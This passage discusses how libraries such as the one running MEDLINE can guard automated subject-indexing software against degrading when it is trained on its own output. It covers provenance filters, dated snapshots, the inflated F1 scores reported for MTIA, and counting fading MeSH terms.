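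MEDLINE would be a good place for a proper test, because it has millions of both human-indexed and automatically indexed records, and labels that distinguish them. Researchers could train one copy of a program on human-indexed records and a second on an equal number of automatically indexed ones, then have both index the same new articles. They could repeat this for several rounds, each time training the second copy on its own latest output. Comparing both copies' indexing with new human indexing of the same articles would show which terms declined in use and how fast.

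### Protecting the training data

A library needs some records that people have indexed without seeing a program's suggestions. Otherwise it can't tell whether its software is improving or just being scored against its own output. Krithara and colleagues report that MTIA's F1 score was about 0.88 when indexers reviewed every article in a trial version, using only titles and abstracts. In regular operation it was about 0.99, which they call a "false boost," because people reviewed only a small sample and the program's own answers were counted as correct for the rest. Against independent human indexing, MTIA's F1 was 0.58.

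Once a library automates its indexing, independent labels for testing models become scarce. In one task of BioASQ, an international competition, teams predicted MeSH terms for new articles before the indexers reached them. The task ended in 2022, after ten years. Its final test set had 28 articles, and indexers labeled none of them, presumably because the library was switching to full automation. The task's last training set is still a valuable record of earlier indexing, but its 16.2 million articles had no examples of 532 of the 30,213 main MeSH terms.

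Random checks can't fill that gap. When Krithara and colleagues wrote, curators were reviewing 100 randomly chosen articles a day, or about 36,500 a year. If a term belongs on one article in 100,000, that sample would include such an article about once every three years. To test how well the software assigns rare terms, a library has to look for works that might need them, including works where the software didn't assign them.

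Provenance labels let a library leave machine-made records out of its training data. In MEDLINE this is easy. Since February 2023, PubMed users have been able to find fully human-indexed records with this search, which the National Library of Medicine provides:

`medline[sb] NOT (indexingmethod_curated OR indexingmethod_automated)`

"Curated" records are those that software indexed and a person then reviewed. A library could include them in training, but the training data would then lack the same terms these records lack. Most library catalogs can't be searched by indexing method, since few of their headings seem to carry a label, such as MARC field 883, that shows how they were assigned. The best substitute may be the record's date. Records from before a library or its suppliers began using such software are fairly safe to use, although headings added to them later may not be.

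Filtering also reduces how much human cataloging a library needs. In the example above, suppose the library wants at least 60 percent of relevant books to have the term *Racism in medicine*. People will have to catalog about 47 percent of new books if the library retrains the software on the latest batch, but only 17 percent if it trains the software only on human-made records. The library could do better still by having people catalog the subjects in which the software misses the most terms.

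A dated snapshot, a saved copy of the whole database, protects human work from later changes. *Characterizing curation* notes that a MEDLINE record's indexing can change with no sign except a new modification date. If a library re-indexes old articles with new software and keeps no copy, it may overwrite its best training data. A snapshot also lets the library train a new program on the same records as the old one and see whether the program or the data caused a difference between them. But a snapshot from 2022 doesn't include later terms or changes in meaning, so the library has to keep adding new examples indexed by people.

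Libraries can also watch for fading terms by counting each term's uses per year, separately for human-made and machine-made records. These counts mean little for a single rare term, because a term that averages four uses a year will have one or none about 9 percent of the time by chance. But if 100 such terms together fall from 400 uses to 280, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and someone should look at the works that would normally have had them. In 2024, the National Library of Medicine said that it would keep evaluating MTIX but had set no threshold at which a decline would trigger action, because it didn't expect performance to decline. That is reasonable as long as the model stays the same, but the literature and the vocabulary will keep changing.
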